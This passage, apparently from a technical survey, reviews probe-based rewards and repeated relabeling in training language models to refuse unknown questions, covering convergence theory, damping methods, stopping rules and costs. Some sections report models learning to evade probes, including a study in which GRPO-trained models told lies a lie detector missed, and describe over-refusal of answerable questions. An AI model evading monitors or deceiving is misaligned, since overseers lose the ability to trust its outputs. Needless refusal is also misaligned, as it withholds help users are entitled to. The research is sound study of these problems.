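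The failure with frozen probes matches the shift in the two-coordinate example. The scores of harmful and benign text fell together until harmful text scored on the safe side of the fixed boundary, although the two remained as easy to tell apart as before. The AUC alone wouldn't reveal the problem in either case.

Refitting probably works because each new probe is fitted to the model's current activations on stored texts. If training shifts all the activations, it shifts those of the stored harmful texts too, and the new probe moves its boundary to match, so the shift lowers the model's score only temporarily. To keep a low score, the model has to write text whose activations resemble those of the stored benign texts. The refitted linear probes ended up rotated by as much as 90° from their original directions.

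Honesty, measured as how often Qwen3-14B avoided contradicting its own stated beliefs under pressure, also improved. On 100 test prompts, the share rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear ones, and 0.75 with 16 linear ones. Each figure has a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05. The figures are probably somewhat high because the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same 100 prompts. The honesty results cover only updated probes, so they don't show how much the updating contributed.

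Training against a probe could in principle make the property unreadable to any later probe. To check this, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the finished models. For harmfulness, their AUC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, and for dishonesty it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Both properties remained readable even in the models trained against frozen probes. On the prompts used to measure honest behavior, new probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72, but the starting model's probe reached only 0.73. The main check uses stored texts, so it shows that the model still represents harmful or dishonest text distinctly when reading it. It is weaker evidence that a probe would catch a new kind of bad response that the model itself produces.

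Responses could score low on harmfulness and still be poor. At the selected checkpoints, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Many responses changed the subject or broke down into repetitive text, particularly with Mistral, because the loss penalizes what the probe detects but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. In refusal training, a model could similarly lower its predicted chance of error by writing something vague when it should say "I don't know".

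Every refit in this study uses the same 1,500 texts with the same harmfulness labels, and only the activations are new. Reusing the labels is valid because harmfulness is a property of the text, but whether a question is known depends on the model, so a probe for that would need new labels at each refit. Fifty refits, each with ten forced answers to 1,500 questions, would need 750,000 sampled answers, nearly as many as the single labeling pass over TriviaQA. Refitting with old labels would avoid this sampling, but it would train the model toward what its earlier version knew.

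### Scoring the text with a fixed copy of the original model

Developers can avoid refitting by keeping a frozen copy of the original model. The current model generates a response, the copy processes the same text, and a frozen probe scores the copy's activations. For a given text, training the current model can't change those activations, which rules out both drift and the shared shift, but the model can still change its score by generating different text.

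*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to reduce hallucinations in long answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labeled factual claims as supported or not, and the researchers fitted probes to those labels. One probe locates claims and another flags likely errors. For each flagged claim, the model chooses to keep, retract or correct it, and writes an explanation. Two more probes, applied to a fixed copy of the model, score the retractions and corrections. The reward multiplies this score by ratings of legibility and relevance, so a high probe score can't make up for unreadable text.

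The full system cut hallucinations by 58%, but training the model accounts for only part of that. Ten points came from the model making fewer errors in its initial answers, and 13 came from repairs to the errors it did make. The other 35 came from placing the repairs in the text as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. With the same error detector and repairs in place, the untrained model reduced hallucinations by around 31%. Reaching 58% also required sampling 32 repairs per claim and using the probes to pick the best.

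The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't become vaguer. The reward probes selected equally good repairs whether they read the fixed copy or the trained model, although this test covered only one training run. That result makes sense, since training never rewarded the model for changing its activations to evade those probes. Prasad, Watts and colleagues caution that more optimization might eventually make it easier for the model to evade the probes than to improve. The probes are attractive because computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas the researchers estimate that using Gemini as the grader would have cost about $344,000.

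Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, use a fixed copy of the model to filter rewards. Their method, ProFIL, targets reasoning that continues after the model has already reached the answer. To label the probe's training data, they interrupt a response at each step and force an answer. Every step after the first correct forced answer counts as padding. During GRPO, ProFIL runs each rollout through the copy, and the probe gives it an average padding score p̄. If p̄ reaches a threshold τ, ProFIL sets the rollout's reward and advantage to zero.

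Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct and the filter catches two of them. Without the filter, correct answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. With it, the two remaining correct answers have an advantage of 1.73, the four wrong ones −0.58, and the two filtered ones 0. Training neither encourages nor directly discourages a filtered rollout. A wrong answer that the filter catches also has an advantage of 0, so it doesn't receive the usual penalty. If developers filtered by predicted error instead of padding, they could stop rewarding lucky guesses, but they would also stop penalizing the wrong answers the filter caught.

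On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the share of responses the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A separate language-model judge that was not given the probe's scores rated 73% of responses free of padding, up from 49%. The effects were smaller on the other datasets, and on two of the four datasets the probe flagged only three and eight of the baseline's 500 responses. Final accuracy on LiveCodeBench was slightly lower with the filter, at 18.3% against 21.4%, a difference of about four problems out of 131.

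To test whether the model had learned to evade the probe, Parekh and Goyal labeled new responses by forced answering and checked the original probe against those labels. The probe's AUC was 1.000 before, during and after training. This is surprising because the same probe had scored 0.928 on held-out data when first fitted, so the test set may have been unusually easy. A new probe fitted to the trained model gave similar results to the original, which is more convincing evidence against evasion. Each condition had a single training run.

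Running the probe on a fixed copy of the model loses information about what the current model has learned. If the probe reads only the question, the copy's activations for that question are the same at every step, so the score is just another label from the starting model and goes out of date in the same way. If the probe also reads the answer, the score still depends on what the starting model knew. For example, if reinforcement learning makes a half-remembered date easier to recall, the current model can give the right date, but the probe may still give it a low score, and the reward would then discourage a correct answer.

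This limitation matters little for padding, which a reader can recognize without knowing what the writer knows, but more for known and unknown questions. Parekh and Goyal warn that a badly chosen target could filter out useful uncertainty or refusals. The copy also takes up memory and needs a forward pass for every rollout. That pass takes about 0.3 seconds for each LiveCodeBench response, compared with about 0.5 seconds for a comparable training update.

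Replacing the copy with the current model from time to time would update the copy's knowledge. Developers would then have to relabel the questions and refit the probe on the new copy, much as IPoET alternates between its two models. Fitting the probe can be cheap. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted a reward probe on a frozen model with 500 labeled responses, which cost about $2.43 to label. The forced answers needed for the new known/unknown labels would add to that cost.

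### Conditions that favor real improvement

Preference training optimizes less directly against a probe because the probe can score every response before training begins. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, sampled five responses to each prompt from Gemma-3-1B. For each DPO pair, they used the response the probe scored as least toxic as the preferred response and the one it scored as most toxic as the rejected response. The rate of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe used for the labels still had an AUC of 0.977 on the trained model.

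When they instead added the probe's score to the loss during ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, the toxicity rate reached 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. With 100 test prompts and one training run, this 3-point difference could easily be noise. The contrast with DPO is larger, but the two experiments also trained on different data. The penalized probe's AUC was 0.942, and probes fitted after training reached 0.973, so refitting recovered the AUC lost during training.

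In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) rewarded undetected lies more than truthful responses to see when a model would exploit this. They used a lie detector fitted to the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to help label about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive responses. A truthful response scored 1 point, a lie the detector missed scored 2, and a lie it caught scored −1. They trained one model on the labels with DPO and another with GRPO, using a reward model trained to imitate the labels for the second.

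If the detector catches a share t of lies, an average lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points, so lying at random earns more than telling the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. But under GRPO, the model gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time once the detection rate fell below about 70%. At 70%, the average lie would earn −0.1, so the model must have learned to tell lies that the detector missed more often than average.

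With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. DPO trains on responses that already exist, so the model can't try variations and learn which ones go undetected. Under GRPO, a stronger penalty for moving away from the honest reference model also reduced deception when the detection rate was around 70%. At around 90%, the model stayed mostly honest and the penalty had less effect.

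This detector also read the original model's activations, so using a fixed copy doesn't by itself prevent evasion. The incentive was deliberately bad, though, so the result doesn't show that every probe reward would lead to evasion. In IPoET, the answer key removes the benefit of giving a wrong answer that scores well on the probe. A refusal system that rewards only the probe's score lacks this protection, so any error the probe misses can receive as much reward as a correct answer.

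Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of cases, training on existing responses where possible, strong regularization toward a trusted model, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labeling. For refusal training, that monitor can be a set of held-out questions that the model must answer, with the answers graded for correctness. If the average probe score rises during a phase but the share of correct answers doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the probe, and another phase with the same probe would reinforce the error.

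## Whether the loop settles and when to stop it

Relabeling creates a loop because each model determines the labels used to train the next. The loop has settled, or reached a fixed point, when training on the labels computed from a model reproduces that model. In practice, the new model only has to answer and refuse the same questions as the old one, apart from sampling noise.

One round is usually not enough for the loop to settle. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) fine-tuned four language models on records of their own measured behavior, such as how often they give up a correct answer when a user objects. The models learned to predict the recorded behavior, but training also changed that behavior, so the predictions could describe the earlier model better than the new one.

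A steady refusal rate doesn't prove that the loop has settled. Suppose a model refuses 400 of 1,000 questions. In the next round, 60 questions go from known to unknown and 60 others go the opposite way. The refusal rate is still 40%, but 12% of the labels have changed.

Labels can stop changing even when the model is useless. If the labeling prompt allows refusal and the model refuses every question, every question is labeled "unknown", and the next round trains the model to refuse them all again.

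### When retraining converges

The nearest theorem comes from research on performative prediction, where a model's predictions change the data that developers later use to retrain it. For example, a bank that predicts a default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyzed what happens when developers retrain on the new data every round. If θₜ stands for the model's parameters after round t and D(θₜ) for the data that result from using that model, then

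θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data points z from D(θₜ).

Three quantities decide whether this converges:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters move a distance d, the data distribution moves at most εd. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
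- Smoothness, β, limits how strongly the loss responds to the data. Moving a data point a distance d changes the gradient of the loss by at most βd. The same limit applies to moving the parameters.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least upward curvature of the loss at any point. High curvature holds the minimum in place when the data change.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any start, because each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1.

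A one-variable example illustrates the theorem. Let θ be the share of questions a model refuses, u the share labeled unknown, and (θ − u)²/2 the loss. Training then sets θ equal to u. Here β and γ are both 1, so the theorem guarantees convergence when ε is below 1. Suppose the model truly can't answer 20% of the questions, and the labeling prompt allows refusal, so that learned refusals increase u. This effect is weak in the first row of the table and strong in the second. In the third row, more refusals lead to fewer "unknown" labels.

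| How the labels respond | Refusal rate in successive rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0.2 + 0.5θ | 0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.375 | settles at 0.40 |
| u = 0.2 + 1.2θ, up to 1 | 0, 0.20, 0.44, 0.73, 1 | refuses everything |
| u = 1.1 − 1.2θ, from 0 to 1 | 0.40, 0.62, 0.36, 0.67, 0.29 | swings grow until the rate alternates between 0 and 1 |

Only the first row meets the condition. Its distance from the stable point halves every round, but the loop still settles at twice the correct refusal rate. Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish a stable model from the best one, and prove that the two are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

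Perdomo and colleagues show with counterexamples that convergence can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. With a finite sample in each round, the model ends up only close to the stable point, and their proof for this case requires ε to be below γ/(2β).

### Why the theorem doesn't cover refusal training

A language model's loss isn't convex in its weights, let alone strongly convex. Later work partly avoids this problem. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023), the data depend on the model's predictions rather than its weights. This suits known/unknown labels, since two models that give the same answers get the same labels whatever their weights. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach and requires the loss to be strongly convex only in the predictions. Squared error meets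 that requirement, even for a neural network.

Thresholded labels break the sensitivity condition. If the threshold is 50%, a question's true label changes when its correctness rate goes from 49.9% to 50.1%, so no finite ε limits the response. Estimating the rate from sampled answers makes this change gradual. With ten answers per question and a threshold of five correct, a one-point rise in a correctness rate near 50% makes a "known" label about 2.5 points more likely. With 50 answers and a threshold of 25, the increase is 5.6 points. More samples therefore lower the noise floor but make the labels more sensitive to small changes in the model.

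Refusal training also runs for a limited number of steps and rarely reaches the minimum of its loss, so applying the theorem to it is an inference. No published study appears to have measured how strongly known/unknown labels respond to a round of refusal training. As in the theorem, a loop is probably more likely to settle if the labels respond weakly to the previous round.

### Theory that fits better

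Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, drops the requirement that the model's influence be small. The average outcome has a part s that doesn't depend on the model, called the stable signal, plus c times the current prediction fₜ. With squared loss and a penalty δf² on large predictions, retraining gives

fₜ₊₁ = (s + c fₜ)/(1 + δ).

Unless it starts at the fixed point, the loop converges exactly when |c| < 1 + δ. A large enough penalty therefore makes it converge however strong the feedback is, and the result is proportional to the stable signal.

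In refusal training, the stable signal would be what the model can answer when forced, and the feedback would be the effect of learned refusals on the labels. Forced answers reduce c directly. DPO and GRPO usually penalize distance from a reference model instead of large predictions, but the algebra is similar. If the reference is the starting model f₀, the update becomes (s + c fₜ + δf₀)/(1 + δ), and the condition for convergence is the same. In the second row of the table, a penalty with δ = 1 toward a starting model that never refuses changes the update to 0.1 + 0.6θ, so the refusal rate settles at 25% instead of 100%.

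This supports keeping each round's model close to the starting model. Restarting every round from the starting model's weights helps for the same reason, if a penalty or a short training run keeps the new model nearby. A restart alone isn't enough, because the loop can still fail under Perdomo and colleagues' update rule, in which the previous model influences the next one only through the data. No published study appears to have tested whether restarts stabilize repeated refusal training.

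Missing grades are a separate danger, because a labeling pass that allows refusal gets no answer to grade when the model refuses. Similarly, a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it gives them a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on the accepted cases can put the model as far from the right solution as the parameter range allows in a single round, even if the population doesn't react to the model.

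Their remedy is to assume a range for each missing probability and train against the worst case within it. This keeps the model within a bounded distance of the solution that complete labels would give, and narrower ranges tighten the bound. In refusal training, developers have a simpler remedy, which is to force the model to answer.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that when a model supplies its own reward instead of using an answer key, repeated updates can be stable even from a poor starting model, provided the model class can represent the right solution. The proof doesn't cover refusals or thresholded labels, and the collapse of majority-vote training shows that self-generated rewards aren't stable in general.

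### How a label can alternate forever

Perdomo and colleagues give a minimal example of a threshold that prevents settling. The outcome is 1 if the model's parameter θ is below one half and 0 otherwise, and each round of training sets θ equal to the outcome. No stable point exists, so θ alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

A known/unknown label keeps flipping only under a particular kind of feedback. Training on a question's correct answer normally raises accuracy on that question, so a "known" label tends to stay. Training on similar questions can have the opposite effect. Suppose developers split the questions into two halves and relabel each half with a model trained on the other. A group of similar questions, spread across both halves, has a correctness rate of 55%, just above the 50% threshold for a "known" label.

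1. The pass labels the group known. Training teaches the model half-remembered answers, which interfere with its recall of the related facts in the other half, and the correctness rate drops to 45%.
2. The next pass labels the group unknown. The refusal targets teach no facts, so there is no interference and the rate returns to 55%.
3. The next pass labels the group known again, and the cycle repeats.

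The numbers are invented, but Gekhman and colleagues observed both effects outside a loop.

Comparing labels two rounds apart distinguishes such a cycle from noise. With 50 answers per question, labels for the group above would differ about 63% of the time between consecutive rounds, but only about 36% between rounds two apart. If noise alone caused the changes, the two figures would be the same.

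### Separate thresholds and averaged labels

The simplest way to damp the loop is to use one threshold for relabeling a question as known and a lower one for relabeling it as unknown. With ten answers per question, an unknown question might become known at seven correct answers, and a known one might become unknown at three. Between these values, the question keeps its old label. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, the question's label changes in 17% of passes, compared with 47% under a single threshold of five.

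The drawback is that labels respond more slowly to real changes. If a question's correctness rate rises from 20% to 60%, each pass has only a 38% chance of producing seven correct answers, so the label takes 2.6 rounds on average to change. Questions in the middle range also depend heavily on their first label, so it is worth sampling more answers in the first pass. This method seems to be untested in refusal training.

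Averaging over rounds also damps the loop, but it mainly helps against swings. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that training on the average of the last two rounds' data relaxes their convergence limit from 1 to about 1.155. In their credit-scoring simulation, this cut the change in loss caused by each new model nearly in half, and longer windows brought progressively smaller further reductions. In the one-variable example, two-round averaging makes the alternating loop settle at 50%, but it slows the loop that already converged and doesn't stop the drifting loop from reaching constant refusal.

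Keeping all the old data can slow a loop much more. For language models trained repeatedly on a mixture of real and model-written text, Hardt shows that the error shrinks by a constant factor per round if each round uses only new data. If developers also keep all earlier data and half of each addition is real text, the error after t rounds shrinks roughly as 1/√t, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds.

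*ConsistRM* tests averaged labels in practice. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, trained language models to judge which of two responses is better, without using human labels as rewards. The model judges each pair eight times. A vote for one response counts as +1 and a vote for the other as −1. The training label is the sign of

average of the current votes + average of the pair's past labels.

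If the sum is zero, the pair earns no reward. Suppose three current votes are +1 and five are −1, for an average of −0.25, while the past labels average +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the label stays positive even though most current votes are negative.

The table shows the average score of Qwen3-8B on five tests of preference judgment.

| Labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 70.9 |
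| Current votes and past labels | 73.5 |
| Past labels only | 72.3 |
| Current votes only | 70.4 |
| Human labels, ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.5 |

Dropping the past labels hurt performance the most, by 3.2 points according to the paper. Under the published formula, a pair without current votes keeps its first label forever, so the "past labels only" row amounts to training on fixed labels from the starting model. Combining fixed and constantly refreshed labels worked best, but fixed labels alone beat refreshed ones by almost two points, which agrees with Shafayat and colleagues' finding that fixed majority-vote labels kept training stable.

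The accuracy of the combined labels rose from 80.25% to 91.5% during training. However, the procedure wasn't entirely free of human labels, because Liang and colleagues used them to remove the pairs that the model already judged correctly all eight times. The rule can also make early mistakes hard to correct. If all of a pair's past labels are +1, eight votes for −1 only bring the sum to zero, and reversing the label takes a second nearly unanimous vote. For refusal training, developers could reduce the effect of a single mistaken label by storing the measured correctness rates instead of the finished labels.

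### A slowly updated teacher

Another way to slow the labels down is to take them from a separate copy of the model that changes gradually. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried this for math problems without an answer key. A teacher model answers each problem eight times, and its majority answer becomes the label for training the student with GRPO. After each step, the teacher's weights become

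α × old teacher weights + (1 − α) × current student weights,

with α rising from 0.99 to 0.9999. At 0.99, an old set of weights loses half its influence in about 69 steps. At 0.9999, this takes almost 7,000 steps, so the teacher is nearly frozen by the end of training.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base, in percent, after training on about 14,000 problems from DAPO. The first three rows use majority votes.

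| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 91.7 | 78.6 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Fixed teacher | 88.4 | 78.0 | 51.7 | 15.9 |
| Slowly updated teacher | 94.0 | 80.6 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| Answer key | 87.2 | 86.6 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

The slowly updated teacher did better than both the current model and the fixed teacher on all four tests. Its labels grew steadily more accurate during training, while the fixed teacher's accuracy stayed nearly flat. Labels from the current model improved briefly and then fell to almost zero accuracy, so the scores in the first row presumably come from a checkpoint before the collapse. The slowly updated teacher also beat the answer key on GSM8K, but the answer key was clearly better on the three harder tests.

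In refusal training with an answer key, the teacher could be required to answer every question, and a grader could mark its answers. The labels would then lag behind the model's knowledge and change less from step to step. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues trained a model to refuse, so their results show only that damping can stabilize labels a model makes for itself.

Damping also can't fix a bad end state. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that averaging past data does not move the stable points. If constant refusal is stable under the labeling procedure, a slow teacher can still drift there along with its student. Developers have to remove that end state by changing the labels, as forced answers do.

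### A stopping rule

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a common practice of stopping retraining once the updates to the model's weights fall below a threshold. Weight changes are a poor guide for refusal training, especially with restarts, because two training runs can end with different weights and still produce models that answer the same questions correctly and refuse the same ones. Labels and answers to held-out questions are better to monitor. Developers can stop as soon as one of the following happens.

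1. Label changes reach the noise floor. With 1,000 questions and about 20% raw disagreement, that means drift below roughly 2.6 percentage points. If labels two rounds apart agree better than labels from consecutive rounds, the loop is cycling, and more rounds won't settle it. Developers can then drop the cycling questions or give them separate thresholds.
2. Forced-answer accuracy on the refused questions starts to rise. Suppose the model refused 350 of 1,000 held-out questions last round and got 35 of them right when forced. This round it refuses 420 and gets 84 right, so the accuracy has gone from 10% to 20%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Whether the model has learned new facts or begun to refuse familiar questions, more of its refusals are now needless.
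3. Held-out reliability stops improving. The Truthful Helpfulness Score suits this comparison, since every round has the same starting model. A gain counts only if it is larger than the sampling error.

If only the first condition applies, the loop has settled and developers can keep the newest model. If the second or third applies, they should go back to the round with the best held-out results. Rising accuracy on refused questions can also be a reason to fix the labels before trying again, particularly if the labeling prompt allowed refusals. The final evaluation needs a separate set of questions, because the best score from several rounds may be high partly by luck.

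Developers can use refusal rates from three consecutive models to estimate early where the rate will settle. In Hardt's equation, each change is a constant multiple of the one before. If the rate goes from 20% to 30% to 35%, the changes are halving and the rate should settle at about 40%. If the changes grow from round to round, developers should stop and look for feedback in the labels. The estimate is rough because it uses only three measurements, and real training may not follow the equation.

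Three rounds is a sensible default limit. Deng and colleagues saw no significant improvement after three, and IPoET's third round added almost nothing. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the fourth iteration of DPO undid most of the earlier gains.

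## What relabeling costs and what one careful pass achieves

A loop of three rounds needs three labeling passes, plus smaller passes to measure drift. When a large language model grades the answers, grading uses most of the compute in a pass, so the choice of grader can affect total compute more than the number of rounds does.

### The arithmetic of one pass

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes. Generating the answers therefore takes about

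questions × samples × tokens per answer × 2 × parameters.

If an 8-billion-parameter model answers each of 10,000 questions ten times, at 64 tokens per answer, it writes 6.4 million tokens. This takes 1.0 × 10^17 operations, or about two per parameter per token. Fine-tuning takes about six operations per parameter per token because it also computes gradients, so one epoch, or single run through the data, on a million tokens takes 0.5 × 10^17 operations. Generating the answers takes about twice as much compute as training on the resulting labels.

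The same formula applies to grading. If a 70-billion-parameter judge reads 300 tokens per answer, including the instructions, question and key, it performs 4.2 × 10^18 operations, about 40 times as many as generation. One Nvidia H100 processor running at 40% of its peak speed would take roughly three hours to do this.

The table varies the example. Figures are in units of 10^17 operations.

| Labeling pass over 10,000 questions | Generation | Grading | Total |
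|---|---|---|---|
| 10 samples, 70B judge | 1.0 | 42 | 43 |
| 10 samples, 8B judge | 1.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 10 samples, exact matching | 1.0 | almost 0 | 1.0 |
| 256 samples, exact matching | 26 | almost 0 | 26 |
| 256 samples, 70B judge | 26 | 1,075 | 1,100 |
| 10 samples with 4,000 tokens of reasoning, 70B judge reads only the final answer | 64 | 42 | 106 |

These figures understate generation time, because a model generates one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently than processing the input. They also leave out the prompt. A forcing prompt with ten worked examples can be longer than the answer, so the software should process it once and reuse the result for all the samples.

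GRPO needs no extra computation for the labels, but the training still takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 19,200 questions and had a 70-billion-parameter judge grade all 153,600, whereas R-Tuning would need 19,200 graded responses for the same questions. Groups of four would halve the number of responses, but they made KARL's labels too noisy.

Refitting a linear probe takes very little compute once the labels exist. Recording the activations for 10,000 questions of 50 tokens each takes 0.08 × 10^17 operations, and fitting the weights takes far less. Fitting a full-model estimator like IPoET's takes 5.5 × 10^17 operations for one epoch over the 100,000 graded answers, each about 114 tokens long with its question. Both need fresh grades, and producing them with a 70-billion-parameter judge takes more compute than either fit.

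### Two measured bills

Grading also took the most time in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models to write accurate long answers. On 16 H100 GPUs, generating the responses for one training step took about 35 seconds, and grading them with small local models took 127 seconds. With FActScore, which checks each claim in an answer separately, the whole step took 1,141 seconds instead of 212. Preparing the local models took 20 hours on four H100s. If both versions ran on the same 16 GPUs, the local models saved as much GPU time as their preparation had used within about 20 steps.

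*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) checked 3,468 training responses claim by claim at a cost of $43.98, using GPT-5 mini for every step except sampling the answers. Grading roughly 400,000 short answers accounted for $10.92 of that. At the same price per token, grading the 100,000 answers in the worked example would cost about $4.

Their largest expense was $27.64 for writing questions about the claims. The questions depend on the text, not the model, so a second pass with a later model could reuse them and would cost about $14 plus sampling.

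So cost is seldom a good reason to skip a second pass when the model is small and the answers are short. It matters more for larger jobs. Grading 256 answers to each of TriviaQA's 87,622 training questions would alone cost about $900 at the same rate.

### Spending less on each pass

Developers can save most easily on grading by accepting exact matches automatically, sending only the remaining answers to a judge, and grading identical answers to a question once. A smaller judge may also be good enough. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, two judges with 8 and 9 billion parameters agreed closely on TriviaQA, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.96. Their kappa on SciQ was 0.83, partly because some questions have several valid answers and the key lists only one. Two small judges can make the same mistakes, so a sample is worth checking by hand.

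Sampling in stages saves more because developers can stop once the label is settled. With ten samples and a threshold of five, that takes five correct answers or six wrong ones. A question the model always gets right needs five samples, one it never gets right needs six, and one it gets right half the time needs 8.3 on average. If 60% of the questions are at the extremes, stopping early saves about a third of the answers and produces the same labels. But it doesn't give a full correctness rate for each question, which the next method needs.

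Under the any-correct rule, sampling can stop at the first correct answer. If 30% of the questions get no correct answer in 256 samples and the rest need ten samples on average, the mean falls from 256 samples per question to 84.

After a full first pass, developers can relabel only the questions near the threshold, such as those with two to eight correct answers in ten. If these make up 40% of the set, the second pass takes 40% as much work. But it can miss questions that the model went from never answering correctly to usually answering correctly, which are the clearest cases of an outdated "I don't know" target. To catch these, developers need to relabel a random sample of the other questions too. They should estimate drift from a random sample of all the questions.

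A random sample can also show whether any larger pass is needed. With 1,000 questions and ten answers per question, the first drift measurement requires one extra pass with the starting model and two with the trained model, for a total of 30,000 answers. That is 30% of the answers in a full pass over 10,000 questions, but only 3% of those in a full pass over TriviaQA. CRaFT makes two full passes before the final training run.

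In reinforcement learning, developers can save compute by training on stored rollouts. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model trained on a single stored set reached 74.1% accuracy. Generating new rollouts at every update took 64 times as many tokens and raised accuracy to 75.3%. The experiment didn't involve refusal training, in which stored rollouts would also carry old known/unknown labels. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the standard correction for changes in the model since the rollouts were generated does not make very old rollouts equivalent to fresh ones.

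*SERA* (2026) reuses old grades in another way. It counts each question's successes, gives older results less weight after each epoch, and uses the estimated success rate to set how many rollouts the question gets next. Keeping such counts could make KARL's labels less noisy, but only if training went through the questions several times.

### Discarding borderline questions with GeoDe

A loop has to do better than one well-designed pass. GeoDe, the method in *Purging the Gray Zone* (April 2026), needs very few sampled answers.

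1. The model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions once each, and a judge marks the answers.
2. A linear probe learns to predict those marks from the final layer's activations at the end of the question.
3. The probe scores the remaining 77,622 questions. GeoDe computes each one's distance from the boundary between known and unknown, |w·h + b|/‖w‖, and keeps the farthest 25%, about 19,400 questions.
4. The questions on the known side keep their correct answers as targets, and the others get "I don't know". The model then trains on them for three epochs.

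So the model generates about 1% as many answers as in Cheng and colleagues' pass over the same training set. The table shows reliability scores averaged over three runs. The score combines how well the trained model answers questions the starting model could answer correctly with how well it refuses questions the starting model could not.

| Labels | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | Qwen3 8B, Natural Questions |
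|---|---|---|---|---|
| One graded answer (R-Tuning) | 74.4 | 58.7 | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Probe, no distance filter | 75.7 | 62.5 | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Probe, farthest 25% (GeoDe) | 77.1 | 64.0 | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Ten graded answers, unanimous questions only | not reported | not reported | 76.2 | 60.0 |

Most of the benefit for Qwen came from removing borderline questions, and using ordinary sampling to remove them achieved much of the same benefit. Keeping only the questions whose ten sampled answers were all correct or all wrong came within 1.4 points of GeoDe on TriviaQA. It also beat the 75.6 scored by a version of GeoDe that reads activations at the end of the answer. The probe's main advantage is that it doesn't need ten answers to every question.

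Distance from the boundary affected Qwen's TriviaQA score, which was 74.6 after training on questions in the middle of the range and 73.2 after training on those nearest the boundary. But a stricter filter can leave too little data. Keeping only the farthest 6.25% of questions lowered the score to 68.1.

GeoDe's reliability score relies on the starting model's labels, so it can't show whether those labels went out of date. The method can also cause over-refusal outside its training setting. When Qwen received passages containing the answer, GeoDe lowered the model's share of correct answers from 71.2% to 51.5%, while R-Tuning lowered it to 61.0%.

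### Fitting the training answers to the model's knowledge

Becker and colleagues (August 2026) apply the idea of a known/unknown label to individual claims in long answers. Their method, Recall Rewrite, edits the answers the model will train on to remove facts the model can't recall.

1. GPT-5 mini splits each training response into claims and picks out those that depend on factual knowledge.
2. It writes five differently worded questions about each of those claims, and the base model answers each question twice.
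3. GPT-5 mini compares the answers with the claim. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
4. It rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

For Qwen3-4B-Base, 79% of the 39,853 knowledge-dependent claims were known, and 302 of the responses became refusals. Becker and colleagues then asked the trained model for biographies of 500 people. Training on the original responses gave 4 refusals, and the evidence supported 36.0% of the claims in the biographies. Recall Rewrite gave 252 refusals and raised the supported share to 56.2%. The model made fewer errors partly by writing much less, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

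Becker and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that is more informative about labels. They varied the share of known claims in the training answers and kept the number of refusals the same in every training set.

| Knowledge-dependent claims that were known | Biographies refused, of 500 | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The content of the answers therefore strongly affected how often the model refused, even with the number of "I don't know" examples fixed. The model refused almost as rarely when half of the claims were unknown as when all of them were. This suggests that mistaken "known" labels can undo refusal training as well as add errors, although the experiment covered only one model and one dataset.

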